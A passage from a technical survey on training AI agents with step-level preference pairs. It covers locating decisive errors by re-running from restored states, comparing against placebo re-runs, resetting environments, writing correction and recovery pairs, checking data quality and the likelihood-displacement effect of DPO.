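where $m$ is the number of positions at which the old and new versions have the same token, $L$ is the length of the longer version, and $d$ is the difference in length. If "choose the 9:10 train" becomes "choose the 9:40 train", three of four words match and the similarity is 0.75, counting words as tokens. The measure is fragile, because adding "then" at the start of the original shifts every word by one position and reduces the similarity to 0. When two or more corrections worked, this measure and one that counts insertions and deletions picked the same correction 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time on web tasks.

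CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed attempts (42.7%). On three of the four benchmarks, a language model predicted or graded the new outcome without an agent carrying out the corrected attempt. Only the short Python programs in MBPP were actually tested.

| Benchmark | Failures repaired | Source of the new outcome | Corrections that worked, with the right answer in the prompt (%) | Without it (%) |
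|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 173 of 330 | Prediction | 60.9 | 61.4 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 201 of 488 | Execution | 54.3 | 60.6 |
| SealQA Hard (web questions) | 32 of 146 | Prediction | 62.6 | 41.4 |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web research) | 149 of 335 | Prediction | 64.7 | 58.7 |

The last two columns come from a separate test on fewer attempts. In the main experiment, the model that wrote the corrections also received the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. On both web benchmarks, corrections succeeded less often when the model didn't have the answer. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an exact test to guide corrections on web tasks. Another possibility is that some corrections gave away the answer and the grading model accepted them. An agent that had to finish the task by searching would not benefit from such a correction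 in the same way.

Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs from each web benchmark by hand. Of the repairs they could judge, the grading model had graded 91% correctly on SealQA Hard and 86% on MedBrowseComp. Three runs of the whole procedure on the same 12 failed mathematics attempts gave 7, 8 and 6 repairs, so the total was fairly stable. They propose using the corrected steps as preference pairs but don't train a model on them.

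### What one successful re-run proves

CSO and CausalFlow both accept a step as decisive once a single correction leads to success. But an agent that samples its actions may succeed on a second try whatever happens at that step. Suppose it would succeed 20% of the time from some point, with or without the correction. The probability of at least one success in five re-runs is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 \approx 0.67$$

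so two out of three such steps would pass the test although the correction made no difference. With three re-runs, as in CausalFlow, 49% would pass.

In the train booking, the rule barely distinguishes the mistake at step 5 from the sound steps before it. Correcting step 5 gives a 60% success rate, so 99% of sets of five re-runs include at least one success. Sorting the results by price at step 4 was harmless. But if the agent's chance of success was 40% there too, replacing the sort with another harmless action would produce at least one success in 92% of sets. A developer following the rule would then build a preference pair that penalises sorting by price.

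To fix this, the developer also restores the same state, repeats the agent's original action, and lets the agent continue, using as many runs as for the correction. At step 4, both sets of runs would succeed about 40% of the time, which shows that the correction had no effect. At step 5, the success rate would be 5% with the original action and 60% with the correction.

Starting each re-run with the wrong choice shows that the agent almost never recovers from it. Retrying the whole task would not show this, because the agent would book the right train in many of the new attempts and the failure would look like bad luck.

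The next table compares three rules for accepting a step, with five re-runs of each action. We assume that a third of the suspected steps are real mistakes like step 5, where the success rates are 5% and 60%, and that at the other steps the agent succeeds 20% of the time with either action.

| Rule for accepting a step | Real mistakes accepted | Harmless steps accepted | Real mistakes among accepted steps |
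|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success after the correction | 99% | 67% | 42% |
| At least two more successes than after the original action | 85% | 11% | 79% |
| At least three more successes than after the original action | 60% | 2% | 93% |

Under the one-success rule, most of the pairs would reject a harmless action. Comparing each alternative with the original action removes most of these pairs, but it also removes some that reject real mistakes. The comparison adds only one set of re-runs per step, because the same re-runs of the original action serve every alternative at that step. The developer can also do these re-runs first and drop the step if the original action often leads to success.

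CSO is less exposed to this problem than the calculation suggests. It re-runs each alternative once, and only at steps where the judge gave the original action a low score. Its chosen actions also come from a stronger model, so training on a pair built at a harmless step may still help. This may explain why re-running without scoring did almost as well in the ablation, even though it probably let in more lucky successes. Since Li and colleagues did not re-run the original actions, the share of lucky successes among their 671 pairs is unknown.

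### How often agents recover without a correction

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use the comparison with the original action to test how well models diagnose failures. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. A model reads a failed attempt and names one step and one replacement action $a'$. Its score is

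$$\hat{\rho}(t, a') = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j(t, a_t)$$

where $R_j(t, a)$ is the outcome of the $j$-th run that takes action $a$ at step $t$, and $k = 5$. They call the second term a placebo, after the dummy treatment in a medical trial.

When Canale and Soulis restored failed attempts at random steps and repeated the original action as a placebo, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. This was despite keeping only failures that recurred in fresh attempts and rarely turned into successes when they repeated the agent's first irreversible action. At well-chosen steps, the placebo led to success much less often. With the best diagnosing model, Grok 4.7, the agent succeeded in 55.8% of runs after the correction, and subtracting the placebo's success rate lowered this only to 51.3 points.

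One example shows how much a one-step difference can matter. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and it failed because its email at step 43 lacked required content. Seven models proposed a better email at that step, and all five re-runs succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email. Another model proposed a different refund amount at step 42. None of the five re-runs with that amount succeeded, but three with the original amount did. The original refund was evidently correct, and starting one step earlier gave the agent another chance to write the email. Without the placebo, those three successes could have made step 42 look like the mistake.

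Spontaneous recovery was rarer in *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studied systems where several agents share web tasks. Restarting a failed task from the beginning up to three times repaired 6.9% of 536 failures. Intervening once at a random step repaired 3.7%, and intervening once at a step with a visible symptom of failure, with advice on that symptom, repaired 20.1%. If every failure had a 3.7% chance of recovery on each re-run, five re-runs would produce at least one lucky success 17% of the time. Luan and colleagues also re-ran 54 successful attempts three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once, so a single success is weak evidence that an agent is reliable.

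The better an agent is at its tasks, the more of its failures are likely to be bad luck. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, which solved 92% of the tasks on the first attempt. Out of 210 attempts, only three failures recurred, and when they repeated the agent's own action in those three, it succeeded 60% to 80% of the time.

A success can also be spurious. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but the pages they found lacked the data. In one complete re-run, the agents guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and the outcome check accepted the answer. A preference pair built from such a run would reward an action that had not solved the problem. Comparing success rates helps here too, if the agent is equally likely to guess right after either action.

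### Telling early steps from late ones

Re-running from an early step lets the agent make all its later decisions again. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that a harmless early step can therefore seem to have caused the failure. Shah's method has the agent choose again at a step, without any correction, and compares the resulting success rate with the observed failure. In the train booking, 40% of runs would succeed if the agent chose again at step 4, because it would often pick the direct train afterwards. The success rate would also be 40% from step 5, but only about 5% from step 6.

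Shah therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again still makes a measurable difference, here step 5. With few runs, the rule can pick too early a step because it may miss a small effect at a later one. Shah tested the rule on artificial examples with known causes, not on a collection of real agent failures.

Letting the agent choose again at a step measures something different from repeating its original action. At step 5, the corrected action is 20 points better than the agent's usual choice (60% against 40%) and 55 points better than its original action (60% against 5%). A preference pair contrasts two particular actions, so the 55-point difference is the relevant one. The 20-point difference shows how much the agent would gain if it always chose correctly at that step.

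*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) also favours choosing a step again over deleting it, because a deletion can put the agent in a situation it would never meet in practice. It adds that a step may matter only because it changes the agent's later decisions. A re-run must therefore let the agent make those decisions again. If the developer changed the choice of train but replayed the old clicks, the agent might fill in a form that no longer existed.

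Some failures happen only when an agent makes two mistakes, such as skipping the refund policy at step 5 and then issuing the wrong refund at step 40. Canale and Soulis note that correcting either step can rescue the attempt. Each step therefore seems fully responsible, and adding their separate effects counts the failure twice. Shah splits the responsibility with Shapley values, which average a step's effect over every combination of the other steps being repeated or chosen again. In an artificial example with two jointly responsible steps, the steps received values of 0.44 and 0.45.

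How the responsibility is divided matters less for training, because the developer can build a pair at each step, one that teaches the agent to read the policy and one that teaches it to calculate the refund. A failure that no single correction can rescue is harder to handle, like the train booking with both a misspelled name and the wrong train. In five of Canale and Soulis's 62 failures, no single-action correction from any of 13 models rescued the run.

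### What resetting an environment requires

All these tests assume that the agent resumes in the same situation. The message history is plain text and easy to restore, but the environment also has files, running programs and sometimes databases. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains why these must be restored together. Some coding agents reset a repository with Git, a version-control program, which undoes changes to files but leaves running programs unchanged. A test server might then still hold the contents of a file that no longer exists, and the next test result would be misleading.

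Existing tools save and restore different parts of the state. *Planarian* (2026) lists CRIU, which saves running programs with their memory and network connections; ZFS, which takes quick snapshots of a file system; and Dolt, which can return a database to an earlier version. A developer who needs many re-runs can save one prepared environment and restore it for each run.

Simpler agents can do without saving running programs. *TenonAgent* (2026) rebuilds an environment between actions from a standard starting image and the agent's saved files. This is safe only if every action starts a new program that fully ends before the rebuild, all lasting changes are in known folders, and no later action needs an open connection, a shell session or a program running in the background. A coding agent that starts a web server at step 10 and tests it at step 20 breaks these conditions.

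Another option is to repeat the recorded actions from the beginning. Canale and Soulis do this and check that every observation matches the original byte for byte before they change anything. Their check can succeed because the simulated office always responds the same way. On a live website, even a changed advertisement would make it fail.

Luan and colleagues restart the agent program and feed it the recorded replies from the model and the tools until it reaches the chosen step. This restores what the agents have seen, but not the state of the websites. In the train booking, the recorded pages would bring the agent back to step 5, but the booking site would still have to return to the same search. In one re-run, an online service that had answered normally during the original attempt refused the request because it had received too many.

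The model's randomness is less of an obstacle, because the recorded steps before the test don't have to be generated again and the repeated runs are meant to average out the variation after it.

Restoring an agent's computer can't undo some actions, such as paying for a non-refundable ticket or sending an email. Shah uses simulated tools instead of ones with real side effects. For the train booking, the developer would need a copy of the site with test payments.

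Web research is easier in this respect because searching and reading rarely change anything, but pages and search results can differ from day to day. Running the correction and the original action at about the same time exposes both to similar conditions. If the developer instead compares new runs with an old failure, a useless correction could look effective because a site has since become faster or easier to search.

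## Writing the preference pair

Once the developer has found the mistaken step, the rejected side of the preference pair is normally already recorded, because it is what the agent did at that step. The developer still has to decide which history comes before both continuations, who writes the better action, and how many steps each side includes. A careless choice on any of these can spoil the pair even if the developer has identified the right step.

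### The shared context

Both actions in a pair need the same history. Otherwise, the DPO loss also reflects differences between the histories. Suppose a developer took the chosen action and its history from a successful train booking, and the rejected action and its history from a failed booking in which the agent had entered a wrong date and corrected it. The model could lower the loss by making any choice of train more probable after a history without mistakes and less probable after one with a corrected mistake, without learning anything about direct trains.

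Li and colleagues avoid this by attaching both actions to the state in which the agent failed. The context should also match what the agent receives in use. Xue and colleagues shorten their agent's older history, so the history in its preference pairs should be shortened in the same way. Differences can easily arise, for example when a hint that helped produce the chosen action is left in its prompt. Comparing the two token sequences up to the start of the continuation reveals these differences.

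The shared history can also come from an expert. In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) sample four actions from the agent they are training at each step of an expert demonstration. They drop any that amount to the expert's action and use the most probable of the rest as the rejected action. They never execute these actions, so the method needs no environment. But it treats every departure from the expert as a mistake, and the agent gets little practice in the situations that its own mistakes create. Chen and Yuille partly make up for this lack of practice by inserting an earlier error and its correction into some of the histories.

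*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) tested whether the student or the teacher should produce the history and, separately, which of them should write the beginning of the current action. The teacher was a frozen model with task guidance that the student lacked. Across three models and four environments, the student generally learned best when it produced the history and the teacher wrote the beginning of the action, and worst when it produced both. These results support the arrangement in CSO, where the agent supplies the history and a teacher supplies the action, but only indirectly, because the experiments used distillation, which has no rejected action.

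### Where the chosen action comes from

The preferred action can come from the agent itself. The developer restores the state before the error, samples other actions and keeps one that leads to success. Xue and colleagues collect corrections this way for the first stage of their training, using sampling settings that give more varied output than usual. The agent can already produce an action found this way, which matters because training multiplies an action's existing probability. Raising an action's log-probability by 2 multiplies its probability by about 7.4. That lifts an action from 5% to 37%, but one that starts at 0.001% reaches only 0.007%.

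When resampling fails because the agent never finds a good action, a hint can help it find one. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) put a computer-use model back into its own and other agents' failed attempts and first told it which step was wrong. If it still failed, they also gave it the evidence that contradicted the step and the data the step had affected. They kept the first continuation that passed the outcome check, and used a teacher only when the model produced none. They removed the hints from the training input so the model would learn to act without them. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a second model writes such hints after a search for loops and for points where attempts diverge.

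A teacher's action is usually better than the agent's, but the agent has to continue from it. In the train booking, a teacher might open the advanced search and set filters for direct trains and arrival time. Suppose the teacher would finish the booking from there 95% of the time, but the agent only 30%, because it often mishandles the filter form. Suppose also that the agent would finish 60% of the time after clicking the right train in the list. The click is then the better chosen action for this agent, even though a judge could reasonably prefer the filters. This is why CSO lets the agent finish each attempt after the teacher's action. The ranking can change as the agent improves, so old pairs may need retesting.

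An action from a successful attempt has worked at least once, though in that attempt's state. The newly written actions that Xue and colleagues fall back on have no record of success, so they need a re-run more. In *UI-TARS* (2025), which describes a computer-use agent of the same name, human annotators find the mistaken step in the agent's own attempts and write the reasoning and action that should have replaced it.

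The reasoning needs as much care as the action. *UI-TARS* warns that when a model writes reasoning for an action it already knows, the text may match the action superficially but omit the considerations that would lead someone to choose it. For its demonstrations, the project therefore had an early version of the agent generate several pieces of reasoning, each with an action, without showing it the right action, and kept the reasoning that led to the right one. A developer can use the same procedure for a chosen continuation, though it requires more sampling.

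### How far each side runs

Each preference pair in CSO compares two single actions. In Xiong and colleagues' IPR, the chosen side is instead the expert's attempt from the tested step to the end, and the rejected side is the student's attempt from that step to the end.

The longer comparison contains more information. From step 5 of the train booking, the rejected side would also include the payment for the wrong ticket and the false report of success, both of which should be penalised. The chosen side would show the agent how to finish after picking the right train. But as with whole-attempt pairs, the loss would also penalise the sound steps on the rejected side. In a 64-step software run with its decisive error at step 7, that side would contain 58 actions, only one of which would be the decisive error.

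A developer who wants to teach the later steps can write several one-action pairs, each starting from its own shared state. In the train booking, one pair would cover choosing the train and another would cover checking the ticket before paying. The longer comparison is easier to justify when an action is useful only with its follow-up, such as making a backup that the agent must later restore.

Even a single action is many tokens long, and most of them are usually reasoning. Chen and Yuille found it necessary to stop long actions from dominating training merely because they contain more tokens. They replace the constant $\beta$ in the DPO loss with

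$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{\max(|a^+|, |a^-|)^{0.5}}$$

where $|a^+|$ and $|a^-|$ are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected actions. If the longer action has 25 tokens, this divides $\beta$ by 5, and if it has 400, by 20. The correction balances long pairs against short ones. It doesn't remove a difference in length between the two sides of a pair.

### Correcting the error and recovering from it

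Xue and colleagues write two kinds of preference pair for each error. The first is for the step where the error occurred, with the agent's action as the rejected response and a better action as the chosen one. The second starts one step later, with the mistake already in the history. The rejected response is what the agent did next, which was to continue without addressing the mistake. In the chosen response, the agent stops, notes that the screen is not what it expected, and plans a repair.

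Correction pairs and recovery pairs train different abilities. In the re-run example, the agent picked the right train about 64% of the time and succeeded 40% of the time overall. A correction pair that worked perfectly would raise the overall success rate to 60%, the rate after the right choice. Suppose instead that a recovery pair made the agent go back after every wrong choice, and that it then did as well as on its first try. The agent would still pick the wrong train first 36% of the time, but its overall success rate would be $0.64 \times 0.60 + 0.36 \times 0.40$, or about 53%.

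#### Why an error message may not be enough

Without special training, an agent may become more likely to repeat an action after seeing it fail. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. Gumaan compared the probabilities the models gave to four possible next calls: one that fails, the correct one and two other wrong ones. Before the attempt, the models gave the failing call an average probability of 0.06 among the four. After the call and its error message were added to the history, the average was 0.54.

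To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the tool had recorded the call. The models were still almost as likely to repeat the failed call, so about 83% of the effect came from having its text in the history, which the models tended to copy. A second failure of the same call made another repeat even more likely. Telling the models not to repeat failed calls hardly changed the probability. Replacing the call's text with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

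The size of the effect varied widely. The smallest model ended at 0.88 and a model with 1.2 billion parameters at 0.25. Within each model family, the larger version was less affected. The experiment can't establish whether the effect persists in the much larger models that developers now use as agents, but *Q-Reflector* (2026) gives an anecdotal example at 8 billion parameters. An agent looking for the display settings on a phone repeated the same scroll from step 3 to step 9, even though it didn't move the list.

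Gumaan's experiment shows that the history after a failure can make a model more likto repeat the failed action. It doesn't show that training on recovery pairs prevents this, because Gumaan changed only the prompt and the decoding. A recovery pair does train the model on that kind of history, and if the agent repeated the failed call, the repeat becomes the rejected side.

Many errors produce no message. For example, the booking site accepts both direct trains and trains with a change. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) points out that when a tool returns a well-formed but wrong result, nothing in the context contradicts the agent's plan, so its self-criticism tends to repeat that plan.

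#### Earlier recovery training

*UI-TARS* introduced the two-step scheme for its computer-use agent. Annotators corrected the mistaken step, then wrote the step that should follow if the mistake had already happened. For example, if an agent meant to bookmark a page but clicked the close button, the next step would reopen the page so that the agent could try again. The developers first trained the agent to imitate the corrected steps, with the mistakes masked, and then used DPO on the pairs. The DPO stage raised success on OSWorld from 18.8% to 22.7% for the 72-billion-parameter agent and from 17.7% to 18.7% for the smaller one. Neither *UI-TARS* nor Xue and colleagues report results for correction and recovery pairs separately.

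*Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that recovery examples help, though its examples have no rejected side. In its method, STeP, a 110-billion-parameter teacher monitors a 7-billion-parameter agent. When the agent makes a mistake, the teacher writes the next step in the agent's voice, including what went wrong and an action to fix it. In one shopping task, the agent selects a green brush although the customer wanted beige. The teacher's step refers back to the request and selects beige. Imitation training then uses the attempts that end in success, with the mistaken steps masked.

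An agent trained on half of the available expert demonstrations earned an average reward of 0.624 across three environments. Adding the other half, about 2,800 demonstrations, raised the average to 0.636, while adding 708 attempts with recoveries instead of those demonstrations raised it to 0.672. Masking contributed little to this gain, since the average without it was 0.665. The advantage over the full set of demonstrations was smaller for two newer base models (0.006 and 0.013), and both did worse on the science tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's corrections were not always appropriate.

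#### Placing the recovery pair

A recovery pair placed one step after the error may come too early. Hu and colleagues examined 619 failures of six computer-use agents and found that 78.1% of the errors became evident only three or more steps later, with a median of 17. If the screen still looks normal, a chosen continuation that announces a mistake teaches the agent to claim evidence it doesn't have. The recovery pair belongs at the first step where something in the agent's context contradicts the task. When an error becomes evident late, that context may no longer include the screenshot from the mistaken step. Hu and colleagues therefore built recovery examples up to 25 steps after the error. Fine-tuning on about 8,600 of them raised the share of inherited errors that a model noticed from 19.9% to 35.2%.

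The recovery action also has to fit the state after the mistake. In Xue and colleagues' published algorithm, the recovery pair has new reasoning but reuses the action from the correction pair. This works if the mistake left the page unchanged, as a missed click often does. In the train booking, the agent has already moved to the passenger form, so clicking where the direct train was listed would hit whatever is there now.

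### Both pairs for the train booking

The table gives the correction pair for step 5 and the recovery pair for step 6, with invented trains.

| Part | Correction pair (step 5) | Recovery pair (step 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Request, shared | Book the cheapest direct train on 14 May that arrives before noon. | The same |
| History, shared | Opened the booking site; entered 13 May; changed the date to 14 May; sorted the results by price. | The same four steps, then the rejected reasoning and action from the correction pair |
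| Current page, shared | 9:10, arrives 11:35, one change, £18. 10:30, arrives 12:15, direct, £22. 9:40, arrives 11:25, direct, £26. 8:30, arrives 10:15, direct, £31. | Passenger form with a summary at the top: 9:10, arrives 11:35, one change, £18. Below it, a link to change the journey. |
| Chosen reasoning | The request is for a direct train that arrives before noon. The 9:10 has a change and the 10:30 arrives too late. The 9:40 is the cheapest that fits. | The summary shows one change, but the request was for a direct train. I haven't paid yet, so I can go back and choose again. |
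| Chosen action | Select the 9:40 train. | Click the link to change the journey. |
| Rejected reasoning | The list runs from cheapest to dearest, and the first train arrives before noon. | The site needs the passenger's details before payment, so I will fill in the form. |
| Rejected action | Select the 9:10 train. | Enter the passenger's name and email address. |

The rejected action in the recovery pair, filling in the form, would be right if the agent had chosen the correct train. An agent trained on many such pairs alone could learn to go back from every form. To guard against this, a third pair uses the same form with the 9:40 direct train in the summary, with filling in the form as the preferred action and going back as the rejected one.

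*Q-Reflector* illustrates this trade-off. It trained a model to judge whether an action on a phone had worked, and compared two orders of the same training stages. One order recognised 87% of the failed actions and accepted 75% of the valid ones, while the other recognised 76% and accepted 87%. A developer training a model to recover from errors should likewise count how often it tries to repair attempts that were going well.

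### Checks before training

A model that writes the chosen side after seeing the outcome or a successful attempt can include information the agent did not have. In the train booking, the reasoning might mention that the 9:10 ticket is non-refundable before any page has shown this. Xue and colleagues' method carries this risk because the model that writes the recovery reasoning receives the corrected action as input. A simple check is to trace every name, number and claim in the chosen text to the shared context.

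There is also a numerical check. *TeachBack* (2026) has one model generate answers with and without privileged information and then scores each answer under both prompts, as part of its training method. A developer can do the same with a chosen continuation $y$ and compute the average gap per token:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log \pi(y \mid x, h) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the shared context, $h$ is the extra information and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. Some gap is normal because a good hint makes the right action more likely. A large gap concentrated on a particular price, file name or error is a better sign of a leak, so a person should read those pairs first.

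**Length and style.** In both pairs above, the chosen reasoning is longer, with 29 words against 14 and 25 against 15. Over thousands of pairs like these, a model could lower its loss by writing more. To check for such patterns, the developer counts how often the longer side is the chosen one, then trains a small classifier on length, punctuation and opening words alone. If the classifier picks the chosen side much more than half the time, these features are enough to predict which side was chosen. Fixed phrases are an obvious cause. For example, Xue and colleagues' recovery reasoning for the first stage of training always begins with the word "Reflection". If only chosen sides began that way, the model could learn to write the word without learning to perform the check.

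Chen and Yuille separate the two effects by writing the difference between the sides as the sum of a decision part and a form part. They argue that the form part can dominate the training signal when every action has the same format. They discard pairs whose actions differ only in formatting or argument order, and show the remaining pairs in several formats, with both sides in the same format each time. This addresses the format of tool calls but not the length or tone of the reasoning. To control length, the developer can ask the writer of the chosen side to write about as much as the agent usually does.

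**Successes that came from luck.** Re-running both the original action and the chosen one also reveals pairs in which the chosen action did better only by luck. *SEPAL* (2026), which trains language models to criticise each other's answers, runs ten continuations for each side of a pair and keeps the pair only if the average rewards differ by at least 0.6. The correction pair from the train booking, with success rates of 60% and 5%, would pass this test about half the time. A pair of equally good actions, each with a 40% success rate, would pass about 0.5% of the time. The rule filters out lucky pairs but also discards many useful ones, so it suits a developer who has more failures than they need for training.

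Repeats don't help if the outcome check is wrong. When Xue and colleagues build practice tasks, they compare the pass rate from the checking program with that from a separate reward model. People then inspect tasks where the two differ widely. The same comparison on the successful re-runs would find pairs whose chosen action merely satisfied a faulty check.

**Near-duplicates.** Repeated attempts at one task often yield the same decision in slightly different wording, which exact text comparison misses. Gumaan parses each tool call and puts its arguments in a standard order before counting repeats. A developer can do the same for both sides of a pair, then group pairs by task, page and action. The number of distinct groups measures the dataset's size better than the number of pairs. Near-duplicates also must not be split between the training and test data. Hu and colleagues cut one failed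 attempt at up to six depths, which gives up to six examples that share much of their history, so they keep all examples from the same task on one side of the split.

**A few tasks can supply most of the pairs.** Long tasks with many failures produce more pairs than short ones, and matching every good step with every bad one also adds pairs. If $p_i$ is the share of pairs from task $i$, the effective number of tasks is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. Suppose 1,000 pairs come from 100 tasks, but five of the tasks supply 100 pairs each and the others share the rest equally. The effective number is then about 19, and the agent may mostly learn behavior specific to those five tasks. Capping the number of pairs per task fixes this. *SEPAL* allows at most one comparison per state for its critics, which limits copies of a decision but not the number of decisions from one long task.

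## Training on the pairs and recognising when it goes wrong

Training on the pairs applies the DPO loss to one step at a time. The loss measures only how much the chosen action's probability has risen relative to the rejected action's, so it can fall steadily while the agent gets worse. Developers therefore need to track the two probabilities separately and test the agent on new tasks.

### The loss for one step

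Let $a^+$ be the chosen action and $a^-$ the rejected one, both from state $s$. As before, $h_\theta$ is the change in an action's log-probability relative to the reference model. The gap between the two changes is

$$\Delta = h_\theta(a^+ \mid s) - h_\theta(a^- \mid s)$$

and the step-level loss and its gradient are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)\big]$$

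$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The last bracket has only two terms, whereas the gradient for whole attempts has one for every step of both attempts. In the train booking, the update pushes up the probability of choosing the 9:40 train and of the reasoning behind that choice, and pushes down the probability of the 9:10 train and its reasoning. It affects the passenger form only indirectly, through the model's shared weights.

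The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ shrinks the update once the model ranks a pair correctly. It starts at 0.5 and, with $\beta = 0.5$, falls to 0.047 when the gap $\Delta$ reaches 6, about a tenth of its initial value.

### From mathematics to agents

The step-level approach became known through Step-DPO, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2024 for models that write out solutions to mathematics problems. As *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes it, GPT-4 or a person finds the first wrong step in a solution. The correct steps before it become the shared context, a correct next step becomes the chosen continuation, and the wrong step becomes the rejected one. The loss is ordinary DPO, so the method was new mainly in how it built the data.

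Xue and colleagues say they modelled EvoCUA's training on Step-DPO. Applying Step-DPO to agents takes extra work because developers may have to restore an environment and agents often correct their first mistake.

Xu and colleagues retested Step-DPO on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Step-DPO changed accuracy on MATH, which contains competition problems, by between −0.8 and +1.2 percentage points. On two sets of exam problems unlike the training data, accuracy fell in five of eight comparisons. DPO on whole solutions was far less stable. It cut one model's MATH score from 53.9% to 20.0%, while Step-DPO raised that score to 54.9%. On another model, whole-solution DPO left the MATH score unchanged at 51.7%.

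Developers still use Step-DPO. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) trains reasoning models with repeated rounds of it and describes this as easier to implement and control than GRPO when the reasoning is long.

### What the loss aims for

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPO*, proved what step-level DPO converges to under ideal conditions. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

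1. The history before the step comes from the reference model.
2. Both candidate steps also come from the reference model.
3. Preferences follow the advantage $A$ of each step, measured with the reference model continuing. In the proof, the first of two steps wins with probability $\sigma(A_1 - A_2)$.

The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

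This is also the solution to an imitation problem in which the model copies the reference model's steps, with each step weighted in proportion to $\exp(A/\beta)$. Step-level DPO therefore amounts to imitating good steps more strongly than bad ones.

In the re-run example, the agent picked the direct train 64% of the time. It succeeded 60% of the time after that choice and 5% after the other, so the two advantages differ by 0.55. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula multiplies the odds of the direct train by $e^{1.1} \approx 3$. This raises the train's share of choices from 64% to 84% and the overall success rate from 40% to 51%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the share would be 99.8%.

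Real training violates the third assumption. Under the theorem's rule, the direct train would win only 63% of comparisons, because $\sigma(0.55) \approx 0.63$, but a developer who builds a pair from re-runs marks the direct train as chosen every time. The loss then keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum, so the outcome depends on when training stops. CSO also violates the second assumption, because a teacher supplies its chosen actions.

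The evidence that training on one critical step is better than training on all of them is experimental, since the theorem does not show this either. Yu and colleagues estimate the advantage of each reasoning step from four continuations, then generate a new pair from the step with the highest advantage. On MATH, this raised DPO's accuracy from 82.4% to 86.8%. In a test with a reinforcement learning method, choosing the step with the highest advantage gave 87.9%, compared with 79.9% for a random step. Their critical step is the one that helped most, whereas a decisive error has a negative advantage, so the results support selective training in general more than training on errors. The experiments also used reasoning problems, not agent tasks.

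### How the chosen action can become less likely

Suppose training with $\beta = 0.5$ changes the log-probabilities of one pair as follows:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | −10 | −12 | −2 |
| Rejected action | −8 | −16 | −8 |

The gap is $\Delta = -2 - (-8) = 6$, so $\beta\Delta = 3$ and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.049. This is a large improvement by this measure, even though the chosen action has become about seven times less likely ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). The loss would be the same if the chosen action's log-probability had risen to −8 and the rejected action's had fallen to −12.

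*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement. When the chosen and rejected actions both become less likely, other actions must become more likely. If those are about as good as the chosen one, such as the same click with differently worded reasoning, the displacement is harmless. If they are much worse, the agent has learned behaviour its developer did not intend.

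Training on preference pairs can sharply lower the probability of the preferred answer, even when the answers are single words. In one experiment, researchers trained small models on one prompt at a time to prefer "No" to "Never". In one model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its internal state and a vector for that word. Suppose the vectors have a single dimension that represents negation, with "No" at 1, "Never" at 2 and "Yes" at −1. Training the model to favour "No" over "Never" moves the internal state in the direction of the first vector minus the second, which is $1 - 2 = -1$. A move of one unit changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −2 and of "Yes" by +1. This lowers the loss because "No" rises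 relative to "Never", but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After DPO, the model's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Step-level pairs could be especially prone to this because their two sides are often similar. In the train booking, the two actions differ only in the train time. If both lose probability, the agent may start to pick the 10:30 train, which arrives too late, or scroll down the list instead of choosing.

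#### Where the probability goes

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a related squeezing effect, in which DPO moves probability from most responses to the one that was already most likely, excluding the rejected response. This would help in the train booking, because the agent already favours the direct train. It would do harm where a teacher wrote a chosen action that the agent almost never takes, because the probability would go to the agent's most likely remaining action instead.

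The same work recounts an argument that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of the chosen response. The mathematics behind it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[h_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

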